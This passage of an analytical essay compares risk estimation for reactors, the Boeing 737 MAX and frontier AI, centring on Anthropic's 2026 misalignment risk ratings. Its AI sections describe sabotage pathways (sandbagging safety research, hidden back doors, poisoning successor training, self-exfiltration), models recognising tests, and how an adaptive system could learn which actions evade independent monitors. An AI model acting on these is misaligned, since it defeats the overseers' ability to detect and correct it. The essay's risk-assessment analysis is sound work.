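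An appendix to the study put the chance that the Browns Ferry fire would have melted the core at 1 in 300. Lewis and colleagues declined to say whether this was too high or too low, because they thought the method was wrong. The analysts had treated the failure of the last four valves as random in time, which implied a 63% chance that they would fail sooner than they did. But the valves failed because the shared tank that supplied their compressed air ran out. Lewis and colleagues noted that, by the same reasoning, a car that went 250 miles on one full tank would have a 15% chance of going 500 on the next.

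### What the regulator withdrew

Lewis and colleagues couldn't tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low. The analysts had handled common causes poorly, which probably made the risk look too small. But they had also used cautious values that regulators preferred and given no credit for the sort of improvisation that saved Browns Ferry, both of which made the risk look too large. The reviewers were certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated", though they couldn't say by how much. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the difficulty of putting numbers on common causes.

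They criticized the executive summary more harshly. Lewis told the NRC that it was a public statement that reactors were safe, not a summary of the study, and that it should not have been attached.

The NRC accepted the findings in January 1979. In a policy statement that its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979), it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the executive summary and said it no longer regarded the study's overall risk figure as reliable. Staff could still use fault trees and event trees to compare designs or identify the most important kinds of accident, but they could not make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision.

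Ten weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. At the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one meltdown in 1,000 reactor-years is about 5%. At the top of its range, 1 in 4,000, the chance is 22%. NRC staff had recently counted only 659 reactor-years of experience in the US and abroad. The accident is therefore some evidence against the central estimate but is compatible with a wider range. The public received no significant dose of radiation, as the study had predicted for most meltdowns.

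The study had also found that small coolant leaks and human error were important sources of risk, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation didn't adequately reflect this finding. The NRC had thus endorsed the study's overall number, which was its least reliable part, and neglected one of its most useful findings.

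Later judgments of the study's central estimate differ. Robert Budnitz, who served on Lewis's panel and later ran the NRC's research office, told an NRC audience in 2015 that the study's accident frequencies were "more or less right", as Bartel reports. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, an industry reply, argued that the average was most likely 12 times too high. It also found the error bars too small by a factor of 13, so even the study's defenders agreed with Lewis that it understated its uncertainty.

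### A four-second assumption

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, which changed how it handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. On both Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high when it wasn't. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the aircraft crashed.

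Much of what outsiders know about the software's history comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it, and its language is often angry, but it quotes Boeing's internal documents at length.

In aircraft design, more severe hazards require more protection. Under FAA guidance, the failure of a single component should never cause a catastrophe. In its hazard assessment, Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as too mild to need backup features such as a second sensor. The MAX had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Boeing had been more cautious with an earlier version of MCAS on an Air Force tanker. That version took readings from at least two sensors and could move the stabilizer only once per activation.

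Boeing could accept the mild rating because it expected pilots to recognise the problem as a runaway stabilizer, an emergency they train for. It assumed they would respond within about four seconds, the time given in FAA guidance. CBS News reports that Boeing has since acknowledged that its assumptions about response times were wrong.

Boeing had evidence of this six years before the first crash. In a simulator in late 2012, one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and judged the result "catastrophic". At least six internal documents from 2015 to 2018 recorded the outcome, stating that a typical reaction took about four seconds and that one over 10 seconds would be catastrophic. Boeing has found no record that it told the FAA, and the chief engineer of the MAX programme said he learned of the test only in 2020.

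Four seconds may well have been the typical reaction time, but the risk depends on how many pilots are slow, and a typical value is little help in estimating that. If 19 pilots out of 20 react in four seconds and one takes 10, the average is 4.3 seconds and one aircraft in 20 is lost.

Boeing also changed MCAS after assessing it. The original version could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, managers approved a version that could move it by 2.5 degrees and could activate at lower speeds. Boeing did not redo its analysis of single and multiple failures, and it left the old limit in its hazard table. It had also judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one, but on the Lion Air flight MCAS activated more than 20 times.

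Several engineers asked about these weaknesses. In December 2015, one asked whether MCAS was "vulnerable to single AOA sensor failures" (AOA is angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). In June 2016, another asked what would happen if the sensor was faulty, and a colleague incorrectly replied that MCAS would shut down immediately. A few days later, an engineer wrote that repeated activation wasn't a safety issue, except that a pilot could fight the software and end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. Participants in a review meeting that month decided against a redesign. Boeing later told the committee that its experts and pilots had considered a faulty sensor and concluded that crews could manage it with familiar techniques.

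Boeing was relying on the pilots as the second safeguard, but they were not independent of the first. The Lion Air accident investigators found that the same bad sensor also set off a stall warning, which shakes the control column, and caused the pilots' displays to show false airspeeds and altitudes. So the failure that started the emergency also made it harder for the crew to understand it. The crew had also never heard of MCAS, because Boeing had asked the FAA to let it leave the system out of the flight manual. Boeing made the request the same day its managers approved the more powerful version, although the committee couldn't establish whether the employee who sent it knew about the change.

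Much of this was within the rules, as with the shuttle's O-rings. Boeing reviewed its own work after the first crash and found no violations. A draft FAA review also found that Boeing had complied with every certification requirement. But according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*, the review implied that the assumptions about pilots' reaction times were faulty.

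### The regulator's forecast of more crashes

In December 2018, about five weeks after the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that MCAS, if left unfixed, would cause about 15 more fatal crashes and over 2,900 deaths over the life of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft. They assumed that 99 pilots in 100 would respond correctly. The House committee gives the fleet's life as 30 years, which makes one crash every two years. Marco Eagle's *FAA had predicted Boeing 737 Max would have 15 more fatal crashes* (2019) gives it as about 45 years, or one every three. The committee's chairman said that similar analyses of other aircraft had predicted 10 or fewer.

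The FAA let the MAX keep flying. It had already sent pilots instructions on how to respond, and it expected a software fix by July 2019. In the Washington Examiner's *'Clear from the beginning'*, an FAA representative said the agency had known from the start that the condition was unsafe, and added that such analyses often overstate the danger.

The decision looks less strange if the forecast is scaled to the aircraft then in service. Fifteen crashes, spread evenly over the whole fleet and its lifetime, come to about one per 10,000 to 14,000 aircraft-years. Airlines had 387 of the aircraft by March 2019. If all of them flew for the eight months until the expected fix, the chance of another crash was only 2% or 3%. That is still very high for an airliner, but a reader of the forecast could have thought that the fix would probably arrive before another crash.

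The second crash came after three months, and the same arithmetic gives about a 1% chance of that. The estimate was most likely too low, and the share of pilots who would respond correctly is an obvious place to look for the error. The forecast rises in proportion to the share who fail. If the analysts had assumed that 1 pilot in 10 would fail instead of 1 in 100, they would have forecast about 150 crashes, with a 15% to 25% chance of another one before July. They had no good measurement of this share, and Boeing hadn't told them about its 10-second test.

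The FAA has not explained the estimate in much detail since. In 2022 an expert committee made 13 recommendations for improving the method, but the FAA declined to discuss the MAX analysis with the committee, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*.

### Cases chosen because they ended badly

The shuttle and the MAX are famous because people died, which makes them a biased sample. Agencies and companies don't usually launch things they expect to fail, so nearly every technological disaster follows a low official estimate of the risk. Studying past disasters will therefore almost always turn up low estimates, even if most low estimates are correct.

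The same problem arises within each case. The House committee collected an estimated 600,000 pages of records and quoted a handful of worried emails. Those emails are striking because the engineers who wrote them turned out to be right. A search of the same size through the records of an aircraft that never crashed would probably find worried emails too. Nobody has counted how many other questions Boeing engineers raised that had reassuring and correct answers.

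Some disputed risk estimates are not followed by an accident. In 1997 NASA launched the Cassini spacecraft towards Saturn carrying about 33 kilograms of plutonium fuel. Cassini was to swing past the Earth in 1999 to pick up speed, and NASA put the chance of its accidentally entering the atmosphere at less than 1 in a million. Critics, including the physicist Michio Kaku, argued that NASA was understating the danger. Cassini flew past the Earth safely.

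Cassini's accident-free mission, like a single safe shuttle flight, is very weak evidence that NASA's figure was right, but strong evidence against the view that an accident was nearly certain. It does show that a dispute between an agency and outside experts can end without a disaster, so we can't judge from the shuttle's history alone how often such disputes end that way.

A physical calculation can sometimes support a low estimate better than a safe outcome can. During the Manhattan Project, some scientists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* recounts that the physicist Arthur Compton decided he would leave the project if the chance was above 3 in a million. The scientists understood the relevant physics well enough to calculate that the bomb wouldn't ignite the atmosphere.

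The criticism of the Reactor Safety Study withstands the objection about selection best. Lewis and colleagues published it before Three Mile Island, and it relied on faults in the calculation that didn't depend on how the reactors performed. Part of the MAX case withstands the objection for the same reason. A 10-second reaction in 2012 contradicted Boeing's assumption before anyone had died, and the analysis was out of date as soon as Boeing made the software more powerful. An auditor could have found both problems without knowing about the crashes.

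### Limits of the comparison with AI

Rasmussen's team at least had failure rates for pumps and valves, and the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a "massive expansion" since then in what analysts know about how components and operators perform. AI developers have nothing comparable. The piece from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), by a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil, points out that safety engineers usually have years or decades of records and detailed causal models, whereas "Frontier AI labs have benchmarks". MIRI favours halting the development of superintelligence, and the piece's author thinks extinction is extremely likely without a halt, but the point about data doesn't depend on that view.

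It is also unclear what would count as a component of an AI model. A fault tree needs parts that either work or fail, and Lewis and colleagues note that even reactors have problems that fit this badly, such as valves that leak instead of sticking and fires that can be small or large. A language model has billions of numerical settings, and engineers can't look up a failure rate for any of them. A developer could still draw an event tree for a model that tries to copy itself out of the company's computers, with branches for each safeguard, but many of the probabilities would have to come from judgment. For cases with too little data, Lewis and colleagues recommended using the trees to map how accidents could unfold, giving bounds where possible and otherwise admitting the limits of current knowledge.

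The other difference is that AI systems can adapt. A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, whereas a pump runs the same whether or not an inspector is there. The MIRI piece borrows reliability engineering's distinction between evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, and hidden ones, such as a flat spare. When testers catch a model deceiving them, the failure is evident and they can study it. If the developer then trains the model to pass that test, the model may learn to be honest, or it may learn to deceive less visibly, which would turn an evident failure into a hidden one.

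Multiplying the failure rates of independent safeguards can also underestimate the risk when a system adapts to them. Suppose two monitoring programs have no code, data or designers in common, and each misses 1 in 100 harmful actions. If the actions were random, both programs would miss about 1 in 10,000. But if a system trying to avoid detection can learn which actions get past both, it can repeat those, and the true rate could be far higher, even without any common cause of the kind that engineers look for. Human saboteurs create the same problem in reactors and aircraft, and an AI system working against its developers would create it for every safeguard it can study.

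## How AI companies arrive at their risk ratings

AI companies have no failure rates they can multiply to calculate the catastrophic risk from their models, so a company that rates this risk has to argue for its rating in prose and then choose a word for the result. Anthropic has published enough of its reasoning for readers to follow most of the steps behind its August 2026 rating for misalignment.

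### From threat model to published word

Anthropic's staff start by choosing threat models. Under version 3.4 of its policy, in force since July 8, 2026, Anthropic commits to covering at least four: people with basic technical training making known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, well-funded teams making novel ones, AI that automates research in key fields, and misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Mowshowitz finds it odd that cyberattacks are not a separate threat model, though he understands the argument that a cyberattack alone may not be catastrophic enough to qualify.

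The misalignment threat model concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have broad access to sensitive assets. It applies if such a system could plausibly carry out sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. For now, this sabotage is most likely inside an AI company, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) considers eight pathways, including a model holding back effort on safety research, hiding back doors in code, poisoning the training data of later models, copying itself out of the company's computers, and undermining decisions inside a government.

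The company's experts then gather evidence for every model in scope, rate each threat and the overall risk, and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the first under the new policy, concluded that the company's work so far passed a "societal cost-benefit test", given that the risks were low.

Colleagues look for gaps and weak methods in the draft. The company had practised this in 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner et al., 2025) rated the risk from the company's models as "very low, but not fully negligible". A year later, Evan Hubinger, one of the report's two internal reviewers, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. Anthropic also showed its internal Stress-Testing Team the passages it planned to withhold from the public and asked whether withholding them was appropriate (Anthropic,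 2025). The company had the main draft ready on August 20, edited it further in response to the reviews, and published the report on October 28.

The August 2026 report also includes Claude's own review of the misalignment assessment. According to Mowshowitz, the review raises the concern that a developer who knows what a test measures may increase the score more than they improve the model.

The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then read the report and the feedback, judge whether the assessment is adequate, and decide whether to approve the report. They also decide what the company will deploy or develop in light of it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally receive the report after approval. Anthropic then publishes a version that leaves out material such as trade secrets or details that could help someone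 cause harm. At least 200 employees receive the full text, so they can tell whether the public version is misleading.

Nobody has to state a probability at any step in this sequence. In the change log for its policy, Anthropic (2026) describes Risk Reports as documents that "quantify risk", but it expresses the ratings in words.

### The August argument

Anthropic previously assessed risk one pathway to harm at a time. In its sabotage report on the model Claude Opus 4.6, the company named the factors that reduced the risk on each pathway and estimated how strong each factor was. It supplemented these estimates with four general claims, including that models trained by its usual methods were relatively unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report.

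In August the company organised the argument around a formula. It covers two models in detail: Mythos 5 and an internal model called Model 2, which is somewhat more capable. The total risk $R$, measured as expected harm, has three parts:

$$R = R_{\text{covered}} + R_{\text{uncovered}} + R_{\text{engineered}}$$

Covered risk comes from misalignment that arises naturally in training and causes harm through one of the eight pathways. Uncovered risk comes from misalignment that also arises naturally but causes harm through some other pathway. Engineered risk comes from misalignment that a person or an AI system introduced on purpose, for instance by adding poisoned data to the training set.

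Anthropic further divides covered risk into risk from known misalignment, which it has reason to think exists, and risk from unknown misalignment. Unknown misalignment can be pervasive, appearing across a broad range of inputs, or context-dependent, with triggers narrow enough for testing to miss. Anthropic then calculates a separate product $p \times H \times u$ for each kind, where $p$ is the probability, $H$ is the expected harm and $u$ is the fraction that gets past the safeguards.

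Eight numbered claims supply most of the values, all in words:

| Kind of misalignment | Probability | Expected harm if it occurs | Fraction that gets past safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High, since examples exist | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Low, taken together with harm (Claim 4) | Low, taken together with probability (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

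A row's risk is small if one or two of its factors are small. Known misalignment is common, so its risk is small only if the harm is limited. Anthropic argues that the bad behaviour it has seen comes mostly from models trying too hard to complete their tasks, not from models pursuing a hidden aim. Unknown pervasive misalignment has to be very unlikely for its risk to be small, because according to Claim 6, catastrophic harm is only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated. Mowshowitz rejects even that, arguing that if misalignment were pervasive and nobody had noticed it, the company would probably not be mitigating it either.

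Anthropic holds Claim 4, on context-dependent misalignment, with less confidence than Claim 3, because narrow triggers are harder to find. Part of the argument for Claim 4 is that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe, and that current models aren't capable enough to do that. This may well be true today, but it will become less true as models improve.

Claim 1, which isn't in the table, is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the checks the company relies on. Much of the table depends on this claim, because several of the others have the form "we looked for misalignment of this kind and didn't find it", which is only reassuring if the model couldn't have hidden the misalignment. Anthropic acknowledges that if Claim 1 is false, many of the other claims fail too.

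Claim 3 shows how much can depend on such an assumption. The company supports the claim with four lines of evidence. It judges severe pervasive misalignment "unlikely" based on each of two lines, experience with earlier models and the alignment tests. It judges it "somewhat unlikely" based on each of the other two, experiments with deliberately bad training and the details of the actual training. The company concludes from all four that such misalignment is "very unlikely".

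Combining weaker evidence into a stronger conclusion is legitimate if the lines of evidence are independent. Suppose someone starts with a 20% probability that the model is misaligned, and each line of evidence is three times as likely if the model is fine as if it is misaligned. Four independent lines reduce the probability to 0.3%. But if all four are reassuring only on the assumption that the model isn't hiding anything, they may be worth little more than one, which would leave the probability at about 8%. The probability for Claim 3 is presumably somewhere in between, because the argument from training methods doesn't depend on detecting misbehavior.

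Uncovered and engineered risk get much less attention. Claim 7 is that the threat modelling is sufficient, because the company thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and found the eight pathways. Mowshowitz objects that ruling out these eight is little evidence against a ninth, because the company prepared for those eight in particular. The pathways would be better evidence if someone else had chosen them after the safeguards were in place. The shuttle analysts of the early 1990s had the same difficulty, even though they had a list of the vehicle's parts.

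For Claim 8, on engineered misalignment, Anthropic argues that planting a capable back door without detection would be hard and that few people would want a catastrophe. Mowshowitz points out that somebody could introduce a flaw for a limited purpose, such as an advantage over a rival, and cause far more harm than they intended without wanting a catastrophe.

### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic had rated this risk, or something close to it, several times before August.

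| Date | Document | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Pilot sabotage report | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Risk Report | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Risk update for Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than before |
| June 2026 | System card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | "Remains" low |
| August 2026 | Risk Report | Low, up from very low |

Anthropic says it chose "low" as a precaution. Under the formula, its claims about covered risk still added up to "very low", and it wrote that the arguments "likely still support" that rating. In a later system card, it attributed the change to "increased uncertainty" after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. So the evidence that changed the rating came from a field that has no threat model of its own, and Anthropic applied it at the end, as a reason to doubt the whole argument.

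The June entry doesn't fit this account. If the rating was "very low" in April and rose to "low" in August, it could not have "remained" low in June, as Anthropic put it. Anthropic was most likely using "low" in its everyday sense in June, which includes "very low". The February report uses the word just as loosely. Its table rates three of the four threats "very low", with or without a qualification, but the sentence below the table says that risks are "low" for each. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the April document, showed a rise within "very low" by adding that the risk was higher than before.

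The threat model also changed between February and August, from sabotage, which included "more innocent mistakes" by a model in a high-stakes situation, to misalignment, which by definition excludes honest mistakes. Narrowing the definition can only lower the risk, so under the same definition the increase would, if anything, have been larger than the change in the rating's wording implies. But the August report also covers more capable models, and a reader can't separate their effect on the rating from that of the new doubts.

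Past ratings can also change. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic revised its February rating from "very low" to "low" in the August report's discussion of chemical and biological weapons.

### No number behind the words

The February report also lacked the strict definition that Mowshowitz found missing in August. Its summary gives no range of probabilities for "very low" or "low". Anthropic did give examples in February. It would consider catastrophic sabotage "very unlikely" if models couldn't reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people closely reviewed their work, and "highly plausible" if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with very little oversight. These examples rank the terms but don't show how far apart their probabilities are.

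Other institutions that use such words define them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for probabilities of up to 10%, and American intelligence analysts use it for 5% to 20%. Neither scale was designed for risks as severe as the end of civilisation, and Anthropic surely means a much smaller probability. But a reader who knows the phrase from climate reports could take Claim 3 to allow a 9% chance of severe, pervasive misalignment.

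The February report does contain one relevant number, in a footnote about the size of the harm. The company was giving priority to sabotage that would raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by half or more. The absolute size of that increase depends on how likely the catastrophe already was. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of carrying out sabotage that raises the likelihood by half, someone who starts with a 10% chance of catastrophe should conclude that the model adds a risk of 1 in 20,000. Someone who starts with 0.1% should conclude that it adds 1 in 2 million. Their estimates would differ by a factor of 100 even if they agreed about everything the model can do and is likely to do.

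The February report also distinguishes marginal risk from what it calls absolute risk, which is the risk the whole industry would impose if every developer had similar models and practices. If ten similar developers each posed an independent risk of 1 in 10,000, the industry-wide risk would be about 1 in 1,000. The summary table rates each threat with a single word, which could describe either quantity.

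### Adding up the terms

None of the terms in Anthropic's formula can be negative, so their sum is at least as large as the largest term. Claim 8 rates engineered risk as "low". If "low" means the same thing there as in the final rating, the total was at least "low" however small the covered risk was, as Mowshowitz points out. The company therefore needed no extra caution to arrive at "low", and its arguments did not support "very low", despite what it wrote.

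Anthropic could reply that Claim 8 again used "low" in its everyday sense and that the engineered risk might be very low. This would resolve the contradiction, but readers then couldn't tell from the claim which of the two ratings it supports.

Several risks rated "very low" can add up to a total that is higher than "very low". Suppose a scale, invented for this example, defines "very low" as less than 1 in 10,000 and "low" as anything from there to 1 in 1,000. If all catastrophes are treated as equally bad, so that only the probabilities matter, three risks of 1 in 12,000 are each very low, but their sum is 1 in 4,000, which is low. Dividing a risk more finely makes each part look smaller, so a company needs to add the parts up before rating the total.

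Multiplying verbal ratings is no easier. In the row for known misalignment, the probability is close to 1, the harm is "low" and the safeguards are "likely" to stop it. If "likely" means 80%, the safeguards fail a fifth of the time, so the result is a fifth of "low". On the invented scale, 1 in 1,500 and 1 in 3,000 are both "low", but a fifth of the first is 1 in 7,500, which is still "low", and a fifth of the second is 1 in 15,000, which is "very low". Anthropic could settle this by assigning each word a range and carrying the ranges through the formula. The range for the total might be very wide, but it would show how uncertain the estimate is.

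### When the argument itself is wrong

An argument for a small risk can contain a mistake. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg examined this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), with the safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, as their main example. When an argument concludes that a disaster has a one in a billion chance, the chance that the argument is flawed is usually far greater than one in a billion. The theory behind it may be false, the model may not fit the situation, or somebody may have slipped in the calculation. The probability of disaster $X$ is therefore

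$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A)$$

where $A$ means that the argument is sound.

Suppose that an argument gives a risk of 1 in 10,000, that it has a 5% chance of being unsound, and that the risk is 2% if it is. These figures are invented. The total is

$$0.0001 \times 0.95 + 0.02 \times 0.05 \approx 0.0011$$

or about 1 in 900. An unsound argument doesn't make disaster likely here, since 49 times out of 50 its conclusion turns out to be fine anyway. But more than nine-tenths of the total risk comes from the possibility that the argument is unsound.

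Anthropic's staff would therefore lower the total more by making an error less likely than by refining the argument. If they refined the argument until it gave 1 in 100,000, the total would only fall to about 1 in 1,000. Halving the chance of an error, with the 1 in 10,000 unchanged, would lower it to about 1 in 1,700.

The 5% and the 2% are guesses, and a critic could make any risk look alarming by choosing larger numbers. But the formula can also be used to work out how confident someone has to be that the argument is sound. With the same 2%, keeping the total below 1 in 5,000 takes 99.5% confidence. Physicists might claim that for a well-tested theory, and even they can be wrong. In 1954 American bomb designers expected a yield of about 6 megatons from the Castle Bravo test and got 15, because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium as inert. Anthropic's argument about misalignment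 doesn't rest on a theory of that quality. The company lists several limitations, including that models may have stronger covert abilities or recognise tests more often than it believes, and that they may change suddenly as they grow.

A single error could also make several factors in the formula for covered risk too small at once. For unknown pervasive misalignment, the invented figures above can be split into a probability that it occurs and a fraction that gets past the safeguards. If the models can't hide, the probability is 1 in 1,000 and a tenth gets through, which gives 1 in 10,000. If they can, the probability is 1 in 40 and four-fifths gets through, which gives 2%. With a 5% chance that they can hide, the right total is again about 1 in 900. An analyst who adjusted each factor separately for that 5%, and then multiplied the two averages, would get about 1 in 3,400. That result is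 too low because it treats the factors as independent, when both are higher if the models can hide.

On this view, Anthropic's decision in August was reasonable. It published a higher rating than its argument gave because something had happened that made it trust the argument less. But it could have shown how much less. It raised the rating by one word, the smallest step on its scale, and didn't explain why that was enough. Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium". He had expected stronger arguments, so the ones he saw left him slightly less reassured than before, though he still thinks catastrophic harm in the near term is unlikely.

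### Thresholds at other developers

Most of the large developers' published frameworks are used to assess whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, and don't require an estimate of how likely a catastrophe is.

Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In each area, it rates a model "High" if the model could make existing routes to severe harm significantly easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model rated High needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before it can be released. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Whether the safeguards are sufficient is a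 matter of judgment, and the framework does not attach a probability to it.

OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, was closer to Anthropic's ratings. Staff scored each area as low, medium, high or critical, before and after safeguards, and the company would release a model only if its score after safeguards was medium or below. The 2025 version dropped the two lower levels.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody took precautions. These levels cover misuse, such as help with weapons or large-scale manipulation, and the automation of AI research. The company takes a more exploratory approach to misalignment. When a model reaches certain levels, the company reviews a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable.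 Like the argued claims in Anthropic's reports, this process ends in a judgment rather than a numerical estimate.

In the framework it published in February 2025, Meta started instead from catastrophic outcomes and the scenarios that could lead to them. It tested for marginal risk, putting a model in the top risk category if the model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of those scenarios.

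xAI did use numbers. Its August 2025 framework set a limit of fewer than 1 in 20 harmful requests answered in its tests, and a limit of 1 in 2 on the rate of dishonest answers in a benchmark called MASK. But these are rates of behaviour in a test, and turning them into a risk of catastrophe would take many more steps. A model that answered 1 harmful request in 25 would pass. If each attempt had an independent 1 in 25 chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have an 87% chance of getting at least one answer. Whether that answer would help anyone build a weapon is a separate question.

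Anthropic's policy used to work mainly through thresholds. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes how earlier versions tied capability levels to required safeguards. The February 2026 rewrite put more weight on Risk Reports and on a public roadmap of safety goals, which the company calls ambitious but does not treat as hard commitments. Holden Karnofsky, who helped produce the pilot report, expected the change to upset some readers. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post giving his personal views, he noted that the company had always been able to revise its policy, though it had been easy to get the impression that it had bound itself.

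AI companies manage risk differently from many other industries. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a literature review, finds that emerging safety practices for advanced AI often depart from established risk management frameworks or may undermine them. It also finds that experts have no stable consensus on the science, so adopting an established framework would not by itself give developers better inputs.

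### Why a company might prefer thresholds and words

A threshold gives staff a question they can test, such as whether a model helps a beginner with the hard steps of making a pathogen. Testing the model can't measure the chance that somebody will use it to start a pandemic, because that also depends on how many people would try, whether they could get the materials, and whether the police would stop them, and an AI company has little special knowledge of these factors.

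Thresholds also let a company act before it has settled on a probability. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having reached the High level in biology and turned on the safeguards for that level, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Two managers who put the risk at 1 in 500 and 1 in 50,000 could both have supported that decision, and requiring them to agree on a figure first might have delayed it.

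The main argument for rating risk in words is that numbers can imply more precision than the evidence supports. Even the Reactor Safety Study, which had real data on components, overstated its certainty. A figure such as 1 in 8,000 for misalignment would suggest a calculation that nobody can yet do. Journalists would quote it without the caveats, and later staff might defend it because it was official, as happened with 1 in 100,000 at NASA.

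Applying thresholds also requires judgment. Anthropic considers its threshold for automated AI research met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a major reason. Under its definition of doubling, if progress normally multiplies effective computing power by nine each year, a doubled pace would multiply it by 81. Staff still have to decide what the normal pace would have been and how much of the change is due to AI.

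The company relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff for its February rating of this threat, a weakness that METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) discusses. By August it also had a test of whether models could diagnose problems that its researchers had already solved. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and the company thought a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. This evidence is better than the survey alone, although the 85% figure is an estimate.

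In February 2026 Anthropic admitted that it had become difficult to confidently rule out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like". In May the company revised its threshold for novel weapons, saying that the new wording better matched the threat it was worried about. Mowshowitz expects that if a leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold or find a way around it. He also expects developers to act if a model is plainly dangerous but hasn't crossed a threshold. If he is right, the thresholds mostly reflect what the company's leaders already think.

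A threshold also doesn't show how much risk remains after a model crosses it. Two models could both cross it with identical safeguards on paper, and one could be 50 times as dangerous as the other. Anthropic's overall ratings are supposed to show this remaining risk, which is the best reason to want them in a form that people can compare. Anthropic concedes in its policy that relying on arguments allows companies to differ widely over what a good risk assessment is.

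A risk rating can combine words and numbers. The climate panel writes "very unlikely" with the range beside it, which avoids committing to a precise figure. Anthropic could define "low" as, for example, between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 200 per year for a stated harm, and its staff could still disagree about where in that range the risk falls. If a company can't agree on even that wide a range, it could publish the range of its staff's answers.

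## Why company ratings and employees' own probabilities differ

Anthropic has not published what probability its staff think "low" means. In September 2026, though, several of them publicly expressed more worry about AI in general than "low" suggests. Most of the difference arises because the company rated the risk from its present models, while the employees were mainly talking about systems that nobody has built yet.

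### The September posts

Jacob Coxon, who worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, resigned from Anthropic on September 8 and explained why in seven posts on X. He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives and senior researchers who sound moderate in the press had expressed fear to him in private.

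Coxon gave no probability. Davila Montenegro (2026) points out in *When an AI Warning Becomes a Deadline for Human Extinction* that the word "could" matters, because people who repeat the warning as a date turn a possible outcome into a prediction. Coxon also made a claim about what other people believe. The AI researcher Gary Marcus rejects the forecast but thinks that about three years inside the two companies put Coxon in a position to report those beliefs. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) treats whether those people are right as a separate question.

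Coxon spent only four months at Anthropic and left two months before any of his equity there would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise safety to keep up with its competitors. His resignation therefore mostly reflected a fear that it would have to cut corners later, under pressure to race.

Evan Hubinger gave his figure of more than 10% in a reply the same evening, writing that Coxon was correct. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Fox LA's *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* quotes a further post in which he cited the company's latest Risk Report and added, "I think the risk from present models is low." He wrote that he was worried instead about "superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement",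 meaning AI that builds better versions of itself.

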